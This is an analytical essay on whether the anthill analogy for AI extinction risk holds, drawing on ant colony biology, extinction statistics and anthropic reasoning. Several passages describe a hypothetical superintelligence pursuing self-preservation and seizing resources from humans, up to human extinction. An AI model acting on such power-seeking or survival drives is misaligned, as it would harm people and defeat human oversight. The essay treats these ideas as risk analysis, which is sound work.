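# Ants and human extinction: is humanity comparable to a colony, a species or all ants?

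## The anthill comparison and the reply that ants are still here

The anthill comparison is an argument about the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). People who build a dam or a house will destroy an ants' nest in their way, even though they bear the ants no ill will. The argument is that a machine far more capable than people might treat humanity the same way. The usual reply is that ants are still here. Humans have dammed rivers and laid concrete for a very long time, yet ants live on every continent except Antarctica.

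The anthill comparison and the reply that ants are still here are both true, but the dam in the comparison destroys one nest, while the reply refers to a family of about 14,000 known species. Humanity is a single species, so how much alarm or comfort people can draw from ants depends on whether a species is more like a nest or a family.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The physicist Max Tegmark defines it similarly, as general intelligence far beyond the human level. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about such systems, also requires that the AI substantially surpass humans in economic, scientific and military capacities. This addition matters for the ant comparison because a builder uses earth-moving machines, not just intelligence, to destroy an anthill.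 An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with human interests, whether or not it is hostile.

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. That view has spread well beyond specialists. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces a burst of public argument in September 2026 to the AI company Anthropic. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people who use AI to hurt other people.

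### The warning

Stephen Hawking gave one of the best-known versions of the comparison in October 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. Tegmark (2015) republished the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies. A teacher of AI had written in about "The Terminator Conversation", the teacher's name for a discussion that came up with every class. Students kept hearing that famous scientists feared evil machines, and the teacher kept telling them that software has no motives or morality. Hawking agreed that the press had got it wrong and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, it is too bad for the ants. Hawking asked that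 humanity not end up "in the position of those ants".

Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, told almost the same story that month to the columnist David Pogue. The two versions are close enough to suggest a common source, and Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark first asks whether Pogue would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk for fun, and Pogue says he would not. Tegmark then asks him to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant, with an anthill in the middle of an area about to be flooded. On Tegmark's account, the ants lose because their goals differ from the engineer's and the engineer is more powerful, and the anthill would survive if either condition were missing.

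The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris moved the comparison to a building site in a TED talk that Davey (2016) summarised for the same institute. His version portrays people more favourably than the others do. In TED's text of the talk, he says that we sometimes take pains not to harm ants and step over them on the sidewalk, and that we "annihilate them without a qualm" only when their presence seriously conflicts with one of our goals.

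In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky told Klein that when a skyscraper goes up where an ant heap used to be, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". The computer scientist Cal Newport reports the remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and adds the gloss that "we're the ants". Newport doesn't dispute the comparison, but he objects that Yudkowsky never explained to Klein how anyone would come to build a superintelligence.

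All four speakers use the comparison to argue that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without wanting to. They are correcting the mistaken belief, which Hawking's correspondent met in the classroom, that a machine must be wicked to be dangerous. A single destroyed anthill is enough of a counterexample, no matter how many other anthills there are or whether the species also lives in the next valley.

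The anthill comparison doesn't settle whether an indifferent AI would drive humans extinct, but people who warn of extinction have other arguments that it would. Hawking gave one that doesn't depend on ants in the same Reddit session, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He argued that an extremely intelligent AI will probably try to survive and acquire resources, whatever its final goal, because both make success more likely, and that it may take those resources from humans.

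The ant comparison alone does not settle whether a powerful agent's indifference is dangerous. World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) imagines a machine to which people matter about as much as ants matter to people, but draws the opposite moral from Hawking's dam example. The machine finds humans a mild annoyance at worst, so it ignores them and withdraws to pursue its own interests. Both cases have the same gap in power and the same lack of malice, but they differ in whether the powerful agent wants the land the weaker one occupies.

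### The reply

In online discussions of AI risk, the reply usually comes from people who accept that indifference can kill but doubt that it would kill everyone. One commenter writes that humans haven't killed all the ants or even tried to, and that people kill ants only when they are inconvenient. The commenter knows the argument that a powerful AI would want to convert everything within reach to its own purposes, but considers it unproven and probably false.

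The same commenter also objects that humans design AI, whereas ants did not help design human brains. If ants had made people find them as lovable as puppies, they would have little to fear from us. Another participant was unmoved, saying that if a colony spelled out a plea for mercy in English, people would be amazed for a few weeks, somebody would make a television show, and then everyone would carry on as before. This part of the exchange is about whether designers can give an AI the values they intend, which facts about ants can't settle.

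A longer version of the reply, from a discussion of Yudkowsky's book, offers an explanation for why ants persist. We step on an anthill every once in a while, the writer argues, but what ants need and how they live barely overlap with human concerns. The writer expects the same of a superintelligence. A machine of roughly human ability might well compete with people for the things they use, but a vastly more capable one would be unlikely to want those same things. The writer finds it odd to imagine such a machine tearing down houses for the bricks, since leaving things as they are usually takes less effort than replacing them. The writer does expect machines to step on people some of the time, and the future to be strange and in places very bad, but rejects the conclusion that everyone would die.

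Because this version names a cause, critics could check whether it would also apply to machines living beside people. One pointed out that ants live well beside humans partly by luck. An anthill needs only a small piece of forest, meadow or garden, and people keep forests and gardens for their own reasons. Ants and people also have roughly similar biology, so air and water fit for humans are generally fit for ants. Machines do not share that biology, and could let oxygen levels fall or rain turn toxic without being harmed. A second critic argued that people spare most anthills because they cannot yet do much with them, and that the wish to preserve nature is fairly recent. Better technology would turn more of the world into useful material. The writer answered that better technology might equally let an agent pick out the few things it wants and ignore the rest.

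I find no decisive blow on either side there, but the critics have narrowed the reply.

Ants have survived alongside humans, who need the same air they do, so their survival is poor evidence about how humans would fare alongside an AI that does not need air.

Another form of the reply is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could spare Earth and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers this by supposing that the machine surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that captures nearly all of a star's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose the machine that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send strangers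 $77.18 on request. The comparison shows that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it, but not that a superintelligence would build the shell. Humans have also never done anything on that scale to ants, which would die too if the shell had no hole.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* extends the reply beyond insects. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The paper argues that agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict or indifference, none of which is catastrophic. But this claim covers agents that are powerful relative to each other. Ants have little power relative to dam-builders, and Tegmark's version of the warning depends on that inequality.

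In an online discussion of an essay by Grace (2023) on why people do not trade with ants, one commenter remarked that ants are doing fine and that human civilisation has hardly threatened their existence. Another objected that nobody knows this. This commenter said that many insect species have already died out, that the data on insects are bad, and that scientists who had recently estimated the world's ant population could not say whether it was shrinking.

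The first commenter conceded that the evidence was mostly a yard in northern Virginia, where the ants had seemed about as numerous as ever for thirty years. The commenter then tried a different defence, comparing a rough figure for yearly extinctions with the larger number of new species that biologists report each year. This comparison fails because a newly described species is usually an old one that nobody had catalogued. The critic raised a more fundamental objection, that even if new species did replace lost ones, or surviving species spread into the gaps, the lost species would still be gone. People who ask whether AI will destroy humanity want to know whether humans will survive, not whether something will be living on Earth afterwards.

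The commenter's last answer was better because it relied on facts about people instead of ants, as any defence of human survival eventually must. The commenter asked why humans should be the species that dies out, when they live in many climates and have clothing, heating and farms to help them live in more.

### Where the unit changes

The argument shifts between the ants in one nest and every ant on Earth because English calls both "ants". Biologists use separate words. A colony is one ant society, usually one or more queens and their mostly sterile workers. A species is one or more populations that share a line of descent and whose members can interbreed. An ant species normally has many colonies. A taxon is any named group in biological classification, and the relevant one here is the whole ant family, Formicidae.

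Hawking and Tegmark both say "those ants", meaning the ones in the flood zone, so they are clearly comparing humanity to a colony. Harris's wording is less precise, because the passage begins with how we relate to ants in general and ends with annihilating "them", which can only mean the ants on the building plot, since no builder has ever wiped out all ants. A listener who takes "them" to mean ants in general will naturally object that ants are everywhere. The subject has then changed from a colony to all ants without either side mentioning it.

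Each side reasons soundly enough about its own unit, since the dam destroys the colony and the ant family survives. The problem comes in applying either result to humanity. Using the anthill to forecast extinction, and not merely to show that harm doesn't require malice, treats humanity as a colony. There is some basis for this, because the flood covers the colony's entire home and Earth is humanity's entire home. Taking comfort from the survival of ants treats humanity as a family, which is also partly reasonable because people, like ants, are numerous and live almost everywhere. But humanity is a species, so it matches neither unit in biological rank, and the dam story leaves out whether the colony's species lives anywhere besides the valley, which would matter most for a species.

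In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) later used an example of a larger group than a colony: the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct without hating rhinos, because they had other plans for its habitat and horns. The anthill is a clearer case of unintended harm, since poachers killed rhinos on purpose for their horns, but the rhino example involves a permanent loss. The West African black rhino was a subspecies, a regional branch of a species, and other black rhinos are alive today. Someone could therefore truthfully answer Tegmark that rhinos are still here, even though the West African black rhino is extinct.

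The table lists the three groups of ants that could stand for humanity: a colony, a species and all ants. The predictions, the warning and the reply are all based on the assumption that a superintelligence would treat people as people have treated ants.

| Unit | What humans have done to it | What it would predict for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Colony | Destroyed enormous numbers, mostly as a side effect of building, farming and flooding | Extinction, if the AI's projects cover the whole of humanity's home |
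| Species | Left many widespread species in place; endangered some that live in only a small area | Survival or extinction, depending on how much of the places where people can live the AI's projects take over |
| Taxon (the ant family) | Killed many of its members and taken over much of their land, without coming near to ending it | Survival, possibly with very heavy losses |

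## What is lost when a colony, a species or a whole family dies out

When the only queen of an ant colony dies, the colony usually dwindles and dies too. Other colonies of the same species then spread into its territory, and within a few years as many ants can live there as before. When a whole species dies out, no colonies of that species are left to replace the ones that died. If the whole ant family disappeared, no ants would remain to evolve into new species.

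### How a colony begins and ends

Biologists know the life cycle of the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, unusually well. The species reached the United States by accident in the 1930s, and southerners now spend millions of dollars a year on pesticides to control it. *The Reproductive Biology of Fire Ant Societies* (Tschinkel, 1998) describes how a colony with a single queen begins. On a warm day after heavy rain, winged males and females leave their nests and mate 100 to 300 metres above the ground. Each female mates with one male, and his sperm, about 7 million, must last her the rest of her life. She lands, breaks off her wings, digs a small nest, seals herself in and lays 50 to 90 eggs. She doesn't eat during this time and feeds the larvae from her own reserves, using up 65% of the energy in her body. The first workers, which are tiny, open the nest and start looking for food.

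About 80% of founding nests die before that stage is over, and the survivors then raid one another for eggs and larvae until a few nests have absorbed the rest. On one empty plot of 1,200 square metres, 10,000 to 20,000 newly mated queens tried to start colonies. Four years later, the plot had fewer than a dozen mature colonies.

A successful colony grows to about 220,000 workers in four or five years. Once it reaches about a tenth of its full size, it begins to rear winged males and females as well as workers. *Pest categorisation of Solenopsis invicta* puts the output of a mature colony at 4,000 to 6,000 winged adults a year. A colony that kept this up for five years would release 20,000 to 30,000 of them, but if the number of colonies stayed steady, only one, on average, would found a colony that replaced it.

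The colony usually dies because its queen runs out of sperm after about seven years and can no longer produce workers to replace those that die. Fire ant workers can't take over because they have no ovaries. If the nest contains young winged females when the queen dies, some of them shed their wings and lay eggs. They have never mated, so their eggs are unfertilised, and in ants such eggs become males. The colony can therefore raise a last brood of males, which may mate elsewhere, but no more workers. Sometimes an unrelated queen gets in, and the orphaned workers raise her young until the nest contains only her daughters, although the mound looks the same from outside. Tschinkel also describes fire ant colonies with many queens, which spread by splitting and can outlast any one queen.

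Colonies of the red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, live much longer. *Shifts in Demography in Changing Ecological Conditions* (Glinka, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) draws on a census near Rodeo, New Mexico, that has followed more than 1,200 colonies since 1988. Colonies there usually begin to reproduce at age five. The median colony survived 19 years in one of the population's two genetic lineages and 22 years in the other. Even before a long drought began, only about 1% of winged females founded a viable colony.

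Jaimes-Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, report a lower figure for queens in the same population, a mean of 11 years and a maximum of 37. The difference is probably partly because the genetic study could include only colonies still alive when researchers began collecting workers in 2000, which favours long-lived ones. *Life history, nest longevity, sex ratio, and nest architecture* describes a fungus-growing species whose colonies die far sooner, with roughly half of the established ones lost every year.

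Good figures for queen lifespan are rare. Of the 78 studies that Jaimes-Nino and Oettler examined, 52 relied on a single queen or did not record how many there were. The two researchers also traced a famous record of nearly 29 years to the obituary of an amateur ant-keeper, who caught the queen in August 1931 and kept her for less than 19 years, until April 1950.

### How neighbours refill the ground

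In *Mechanisms of population regulation in the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, Adams and Tschinkel (2001) report killing every fire ant colony in the central quarter-acre or so of six plots and leaving six other plots alone. Colonies around the cleared areas quickly enlarged their territories, and some moved their nests towards the empty centres. New queens also founded more colonies there than on the untouched plots. After two years the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two sets of plots in the number of colonies or the total mass of ants.

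Pest controllers have had the same problem on a larger scale. *Temporal Changes in a Red Imported Fire Ant Colony Classification System* (Callcott and Collins, 1992) describes a site in south Mississippi where insecticide cut an index of the fire ant population by 98.9% within three months. Small new colonies then appeared and grew into mature ones.

Neighbouring colonies can settle only ground that suits them. When researchers planted mature fire ant colonies in native pine forest in north Florida, most were gone six years later. Tschinkel and King (2013) think the colonies probably disappeared because no new ones replaced those that died. Fire ants do best on land that people have disturbed. The same limit applies to Hawking's dam, because no ant colony can settle a valley that stays under water, so the drowned colony's species can survive only on dry land elsewhere.

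A species can withstand a high death rate among its colonies as long as the survivors keep founding new ones. Fire ants lose about 13% of their colonies every year but maintain their numbers because new colonies keep appearing. Among the New Mexico harvester ants, replacement has slowed. Drought has reduced the supply of seeds they eat, and young colonies are less likely to survive in dry years. In 2019, Glinka and colleagues counted nearly one new colony for every three that were old enough to be parents. By 2022 the figure had fallen below one for every twenty, while 7 to 8% of colonies died that year.

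When an ant species dies out, no survivors are left to rebuild it. Its close relatives still carry many of the same genes, but they cannot produce more of the lost species. If the whole ant family died out, those relatives would be lost too, along with everything that might have descended from them. Other insects, such as termites, could still live in colonies.

### The colony as an organism

*The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), by the ant zoologist William Morton Wheeler, gives a reason to take the loss of a single colony more seriously, even though neighbouring colonies easily replace it. Wheeler argued that a colony is literally an organism, not just similar to one. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces offspring of its own kind, and protects itself and usually its offspring.

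Ant colonies fit this description in several ways. A colony defends itself as a unit and usually resists merging with other colonies. It has a characteristic adult size, which depends on the queen's fertility as well as on food, so colonies of some species never exceed fifty or a hundred ants however well they eat. Colonies also mature, reproduce and age.

Wheeler's most important parallel between an ant colony and an animal is in how they reproduce. An animal has a line of reproductive cells, which can give rise to the next generation, and ordinary body cells, which cannot. In a colony, the queen and the winged males and females correspond to the reproductive line, and the workers to the rest of the body. A newly mated queen corresponds to a fertilised egg.

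If a young colony loses all its workers, a well-nourished queen will raise a new set, much as some animals regrow a lost limb. If it loses its queen, a worker in some species may begin to lay eggs, but without mating she cannot produce new workers or queens, so losing the queen alone can kill the colony.

Later biologists developed this idea into the concept of a superorganism, a group whose members depend on one another so closely that natural selection acts on the group as a whole. Jaimes-Nino and Oettler describe a computer model in which harmful genetic effects came to fall more on workers than on queens, because this made the whole colony more successful. Workers are expendable, as skin cells are. The same review suggests that Wheeler's picture of a colony that ages and dies may not fit every species. Some species, including the Argentine ant, which is known for its vast supercolonies,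 continually replace their queens. This makes their colonies "theoretically immortal", although nobody has verified that they don't age.

Humanity resembles a superorganism in some ways. People divide their labour, and most live on stores of food, fuel and knowledge they could not have produced alone. Wheeler classed human society as an organism, though of a separate and more complex type that forms when families join together.

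The resemblance fails where Wheeler's case for ants is strongest, because humans have no sterile caste. A soldier, a farmer and a head of state can all have children. The nearest human equivalent of a sterile worker may be a grandmother. Jaimes-Nino and Oettler discuss the hypothesis that women live long after menopause because they help their relatives survive. But menopause is a stage of life, and most grandmothers' daughters can have children. No individual's death could end human reproduction. A nest of 220,000 fire ants cannot produce one new worker without a queen, but a modest group of men and women can found a new population.

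Wheeler's definition also requires an organism to produce offspring of its own kind, which humanity has not done. Towns have founded other towns, but humanity has never founded a second humanity. When a flood kills an old ant colony, it may have daughter colonies nearby that survive. Many colonies have no daughters. Earlier research on the New Mexico harvester ants found that about a quarter of the potential parent colonies did most of the reproducing. But a colony that has left daughters loses less when it dies than humanity would.

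### The species as an individual

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual too. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), Ghiselin used "individual" in the logician's sense, for a particular thing rather than a type of thing. Neither he nor Hull meant that a species is an organism. Jupiter is an individual because there is only one of it, with a place and a history, while copper is a class because any atom with the right structure is copper, wherever and whenever it exists.

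The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* entry explains Hull's reasoning. Species evolve by natural selection, which can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it to their offspring. The generations of a species must therefore be connected in space and time, which samples of copper need not be. An organism thus belongs to a species because of its descent, not its appearance. The entry compares a species to a family, in which a son's best friend may look exactly like him without being a relative. Ghiselin compared species to business firms. A new company may sell the same goods from the same shop as a bankrupt one, but it is still a different company.

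If Hull is right, an extinct species cannot come back, even in principle. Some philosophers disagree, and *On the Metaphysics of Species* (Crane, 2004) reviews the dispute. Schwartz holds that beings genetically indistinguishable from humans would be human even if they had evolved on a distant planet. Caplan thinks extinct species stay extinct only because the same genetic make-up is so unlikely to arise twice. Crane also argues that a species needs unbroken descent to evolve, but that this alone does not prove it could never die out and come back. In the same way, a car needs fuel to run but is still a car when the tank is empty.

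This disagreement makes little practical difference to the question of human extinction. Even on Caplan's view, nobody should expect an extinct species to return. If Schwartz's distant humans existed, they would not help anyone who had died on Earth.

*What is an individual*, an essay on the philosophy of biology, notes another, more useful objection, which is that species do not seem to work as integrated wholes in the way organisms do. A fire ant colony in Texas can eat and breed without one in Florida, but a heart soon stops without lungs. A species can therefore survive the loss of most of its parts, which an organism usually cannot.

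Humanity counts as an individual in Ghiselin and Hull's sense because it is a single line of descent with a beginning and, possibly, an end. So does every ant species, and so does a single ant colony, since the neighbours that take over its land are different colonies with different queens. The death of a colony is therefore as permanent as the death of a species, but other colonies of the same species remain.

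### Matching by level and matching by role

There are two reasonable ways to choose which group of ants stands for humanity. One is to match by level of organisation, so that an ant corresponds to a person, a colony to a town and an ant species to humanity. On this mapping, the colony flooded by Hawking's dam corresponds to a town, and a superintelligence that treated people as people treat ants would cause many local disasters, but humanity would survive them.

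There are good reasons to compare humanity to a widespread ant species. Both consist of many groups in different places, and survivors from one group can settle land that another has lost. People are better at this than ants because they don't need a queen and can leave a valley before it floods. Comparing humanity to a single colony wrongly implies that the loss of one individual or one nest could end it.

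But the comforting prediction depends on the scale of the damage. Adams and Tschinkel cleared small plots in an area full of fire ants, and the plots refilled because neighbouring colonies survived. If they had cleared the species' whole range, no colonies would have been left to refill it. Ants that live in only one small place face this danger. Human survival likewise depends on how large an area the AI's activities make unlivable for people.

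The alternative is to match groups by their role, asking which group its own members could not replace. For a fire ant worker, that is the colony. She cannot reproduce, so she can pass on her genes only by helping to raise her queen's offspring. She also cannot easily join another colony, because workers from single-queen colonies recognise and kill ants from other nests. So although neighbours refill a dead colony's territory, they do not replace the colony for its workers.

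Residents of a human town can move to another town, marry there and raise children, but people have no other humanity to join. This is the best reason to compare humanity, rather than a town, to the drowned anthill. When one anthill drowns, it is reassuring that other colonies remain, but a person facing human extinction would have no similar reassurance. In this respect, humanity is most like the last colony of a species, since an ordinary colony may have relatives nearby.

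Matching by role shows how much would be lost if humanity died out, but not how hard humanity would be to destroy. An engineer can drown the last colony of an ant species with one small dam, while people live across most of the Earth's land. Someone who compares humanity to an anthill because humanity is irreplaceable still has to explain how an AI's projects would reach everyone.

The two mappings are compatible because they apply to different questions. Humanity could be as irreplaceable as the last colony of a species and as hard to eradicate as a widespread species. Matching by level is the better starting point for estimating the chance of extinction, because it accounts for the ability of scattered survivors to rebuild. Matching by role is better for judging how bad extinction would be.

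Even if matching by level is right and humanity survives, most people might not. A fire ant population that biologists would call stable loses about 13% of its colonies a year. If the same happened to human towns, about one in eight would be destroyed every year and resettled by people from elsewhere. The number of towns would stay the same, but the people who had lived in the destroyed towns would be dead.

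The losses could also be much larger without ending the species. On the plot where thousands of fire ant queens tried to found colonies, more than 99.8% failed, and the ground still filled with ants. If a disaster killed 99.9% of the world's roughly eight billion people, about eight million would remain, and humans would have survived in the same sense that the ants did.

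## What the survival of all ants shows about the risk to one species

A family of species survives as long as any one of its species does. The ant family has about 14,000 known species and could lose nearly all of them without dying out. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how much danger a single species faces, as a short calculation shows.

### Why a large family nearly always survives

Suppose a family has N species, each with the same probability p of dying out over some period, and the loss of one species doesn't change the probability of losing another. Then two given species both die out with probability p × p, and all N die out with probability p^N. The family survives with probability 1 − p^N.

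If each of the 14,000 ant species has a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of losing them all is 10^-28,000. If each has a 99% risk, the chance is still only about 10^-61. Ants would almost certainly survive in both cases, but the two cases would be easy to tell apart by counting species, because about 140 would be gone in the first and only about 140 would be left in the second.

The ant family's survival is almost exactly as probable if each species faces a 99% risk of extinction as if each faces a 1% risk, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure. The family would have an even chance of dying out only if the risk to each species were about 99.995%, which would leave each one chance in 20,000 of surviving.

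Groups with fewer species are more likely to die out entirely. Frozen Evolution's *The scope of extinction at higher taxon levels can be quantified* considers a case in which 90% of all species die at random. About 35% of the groups with ten species disappear, but only about 0.003% of the groups with a hundred. A group with one species disappears whenever that species does, and humanity is now the only living species in its genus, *Homo*.

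The historical record looks much like this. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) looked for every genus that has died out since 1500. They used the database of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main worldwide list of threatened and extinct species. They found 102, of which at least 79 had only one species and the largest had 21. They also found ten extinct families, five of birds and five of mammals. None were insects, so the ant family has done no better than any other known insect family.

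Families can also survive the loss of most of their species. The island snail family Amastridae still exists, although 94% of its species are extinct, according to *Extinction accounts*, a study of tree snails in French Polynesia. The worst known mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period about 250 million years ago, killed about 81% of marine species, by Steven Stanley's estimate in the University of Hawaiʻi's *New study revises estimate of the greatest mass extinction*. More than 220 marine families survived it.

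### A shock that strikes every species

The calculation so far leaves out any event that could kill every species at once. Let c be the probability of such a shock. The family survives only if the shock doesn't happen and at least one species survives the ordinary dangers, so its chance of survival is (1 − c)(1 − p^N). With 14,000 species, p^N is negligible unless p is extremely close to 1, so the family's chance of survival is about 1 − c.

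The survival of ants is therefore evidence about c. The family would have had a 10% chance of surviving if c were 0.9 and a 90% chance if c were 0.1, so its survival favours the lower value by 9 to 1. Someone who had thought the two values equally likely should now give the lower one a 90% probability.

How much this lowers the estimated risk to one species depends on p, because the total risk to that species is c + (1 − c)p. For the same person, who began by thinking the two values of c equally likely, learning that the family survived cuts the estimate from about 50% to about 19% if p is 1%, but only from 99.5% to 99.2% if p is 99%. The fact that ants are still here should therefore reassure someone about one species only if they already have grounds to think p is low.

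The reply does refute the claim that a powerful, indifferent agent must destroy everything. Humans have enormous power over ants and mostly don't care about them, yet the ant family survives. Anyone who predicts human extinction from an AI's power and indifference alone needs a further premise, such as a reason to think the AI would want the whole planet.

But the low value of c may not apply to an AI, because a machine that doesn't need the air and water people share with ants could cause a common shock that humans never would.

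Shocks common to many species have happened before. Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, estimates that over the last 600 million years at least 10% of species died out together about once every million years, and at least 65% about once every hundred million. If species died out independently, even the 10% episodes would almost never occur. Raup concludes that extinctions cluster in time, which strongly implies that many share a cause. The largest clusters included organisms as different as burrowing molluscs, land plants and dinosaurs. But even the five worst killed 75 to 95% of species, so a shock that kills every species must be much rarer than one that kills most.

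### Partial shocks and hardy species

Most real disasters fall between the model's two cases, because they kill many species together and spare others. The survival of a family can therefore be more informative about the risk to one species than the first calculation suggests.

If the 14,000 ant species lived in 14 regions, and all the species in a region lived or died together, the family would have only 14 independent chances of survival. At a 99% risk per region, it would die out with a probability of about 87%, so its survival would be nearly 8 times as likely at a 1% risk as at a 99% risk. With 140 regions, survival would be about 1.3 times as likely, and with 1,400 it would be almost equally likely at either risk. The conclusion that the family's survival is almost no evidence about p therefore requires hundreds of separate chances, but not one for every species.

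Related species may also share a weakness. Raup describes a tabulation of 117 genera of fossil animals from western North America, in which 43% of the genera, including all 22 dinosaur genera, died out at or near the end of the age of dinosaurs. If every genus had faced the same independent 43% risk, the chance of losing all 22 would have been less than one in 100 million, so something about dinosaurs made them likely to die out together. Raup adds that such strong differences between groups are rare.

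The model also gives every species the same risk, but some are much hardier than others, which makes the family's survival even less informative about a typical species. If one ant species had a 1% chance of dying out, the family would have at least a 99% chance of surviving, barring a common shock, even if the other 13,999 species were certain to die. "Ants are still here" could be true because of a handful of hardy species that live almost anywhere. Anyone who applies the reply to humanity has to show that humans are one of the hardy species.

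### Why a count of losses says more

A better test is to take a random sample of species and count how many have died out. If 5 species in a sample of 100 were gone, the probability of exactly that result would be about 18% if the risk per species were 5%, and about 0.3% if it were 1%, so the result would favour 5% over 1% by about 62 to 1. Without a common shock, the survival of ants as a group, with their 14,000 species, wouldn't help distinguish a 1% risk per species from a 99% risk.

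The sample has to be random, however, and official extinction lists are not random samples. BioNumbers' *Fraction of the 1.9 million known recent species* gives two figures from work by Régnier and colleagues. Official records list 799 species as extinct, which is 0.04% of the 1.9 million known. The researchers also extrapolated from a random sample of land snails and estimated that 7% of all known species, about 130,000, may already be extinct, more than 150 times the recorded number. This estimate is limited because it treats land snails as representative of all species, and snails on islands have suffered unusually badly.

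Extinction rates based only on species that experts have assessed can be too high or too low. *This is the way the world ends*, a study of extinctions among Australian invertebrates, reports that the IUCN has assessed 27,363 invertebrate species worldwide and lists 384 of them (1.4%) as extinct. Assessors may have concentrated on groups they already knew were in trouble, which would make the figure too high. Wiens and Saban found signs of this in 32 insect genera, where the only species the IUCN had assessed was extinct, although some of those genera have hundreds of living species. But assessors rarely assess species that nobody has described, so many extinctions go unrecorded, which would make the figure too low.

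Choosing ants as the example raises the same difficulty. People think of ants because ants are familiar and abundant, and ants are abundant because they have done well alongside people. Nobody replies to the anthill warning by citing an obscure extinct species, such as a snail that died out before it had a common name.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas describes a similar mistake in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A man named David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because David chose people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the result would have been impressive.

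The fossil record has this bias too. Raup notes that fossils come disproportionately from species that lasted a long time and lived over wide areas, so estimates of how long a typical species lasts are almost certainly too high. Selection can also make extinction seem more likely than it is. Tegmark used the West African black rhino as an example because it is extinct, and one chosen extinction is no better a guide to the general risk than one chosen survivor.

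### Losses that nobody could observe

Some possible disasters would have left nobody to notice them. If humans had destroyed the life they depend on, they would have died too. So if people could not live without ants, anyone alive to check would find that ants had survived, however close ants had come to extinction.

Ten years before the anthill interview, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) against concluding that cosmic disasters are rare just because life on Earth has lasted about four billion years. Observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom went further and argued that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate how often such catastrophes happen.

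Their argument resembles a familiar one about fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the catch can't show how many smaller fish the pond contains. Similarly, they argue, history can't contain an event that would have prevented anyone from studying history.

Thomas thinks this is a mistake, and a numerical example makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose a supervolcano has a one-in-two chance of erupting in each generation, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors who looked back would typically find eruptions in only about one generation in eleven, because histories with many eruptions seldom leave survivors. The true rate would be 5.5 times the rate they saw, which is the gap that Ćirković and colleagues cite.

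But if eruptions really were that common, life would have only about one chance in 400 of lasting ten generations. If the true rate were one in eleven, its chance would be about 43%. Life's survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that over a long history this effect cancels the first one, so survivors should expect the true rate to be close to the rate they observe.

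Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth's record from a planet where life faces no risk of extinction. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so her evidence is not biased towards survival. She would conclude that the observed rate is roughly right, and a person on Earth who knows the same facts has no good reason to disagree with her. Thomas admits that the argument relies on disputed views about what people can infer from their own existence.

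If Thomas is right, the survival of ants is still 9 to 1 evidence against a high probability of a common shock. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, that evidence is much weaker for any shock that would also have killed people. It is just as strong for a shock that people could have survived, since they would have been around to notice that the ants were gone. Neither view makes the survival of ants informative about p.

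### Which group humanity belongs to

Even a perfect count of lost species would give a figure for humanity's risk of extinction only if humanity belonged with the species counted. A reference class is the group of cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can be classified in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

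The estimated extinction risk for a species can depend heavily on which group it is placed in. Someone in 1500 who wanted to predict the fate of one amastrid snail species could have placed it in any of three groups it belongs to: its family, island land snails in general, or all living species. The family is now 94% extinct. The University of Hawaiʻi (2026) reports lower losses among island land snails, between 30% and 80% on some volcanic islands. The loss among all living species is 7% by the random-sample estimate, or 0.04% by the official count.

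Humanity belongs to many groups as well. Humans are mammals, number in the billions and live on every continent. They are also the last living species of their genus, so a forecast based on their closest relatives would be much gloomier than one based on ants.

Hájek argues that the problem arises in some form for all the main accounts of probability, although many people think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency, such as the share of snails that die. In his view, the account that treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence has its own version of the problem. A forecaster who calls the risk of human extinction a personal judgement still has to decide which past cases should inform it.

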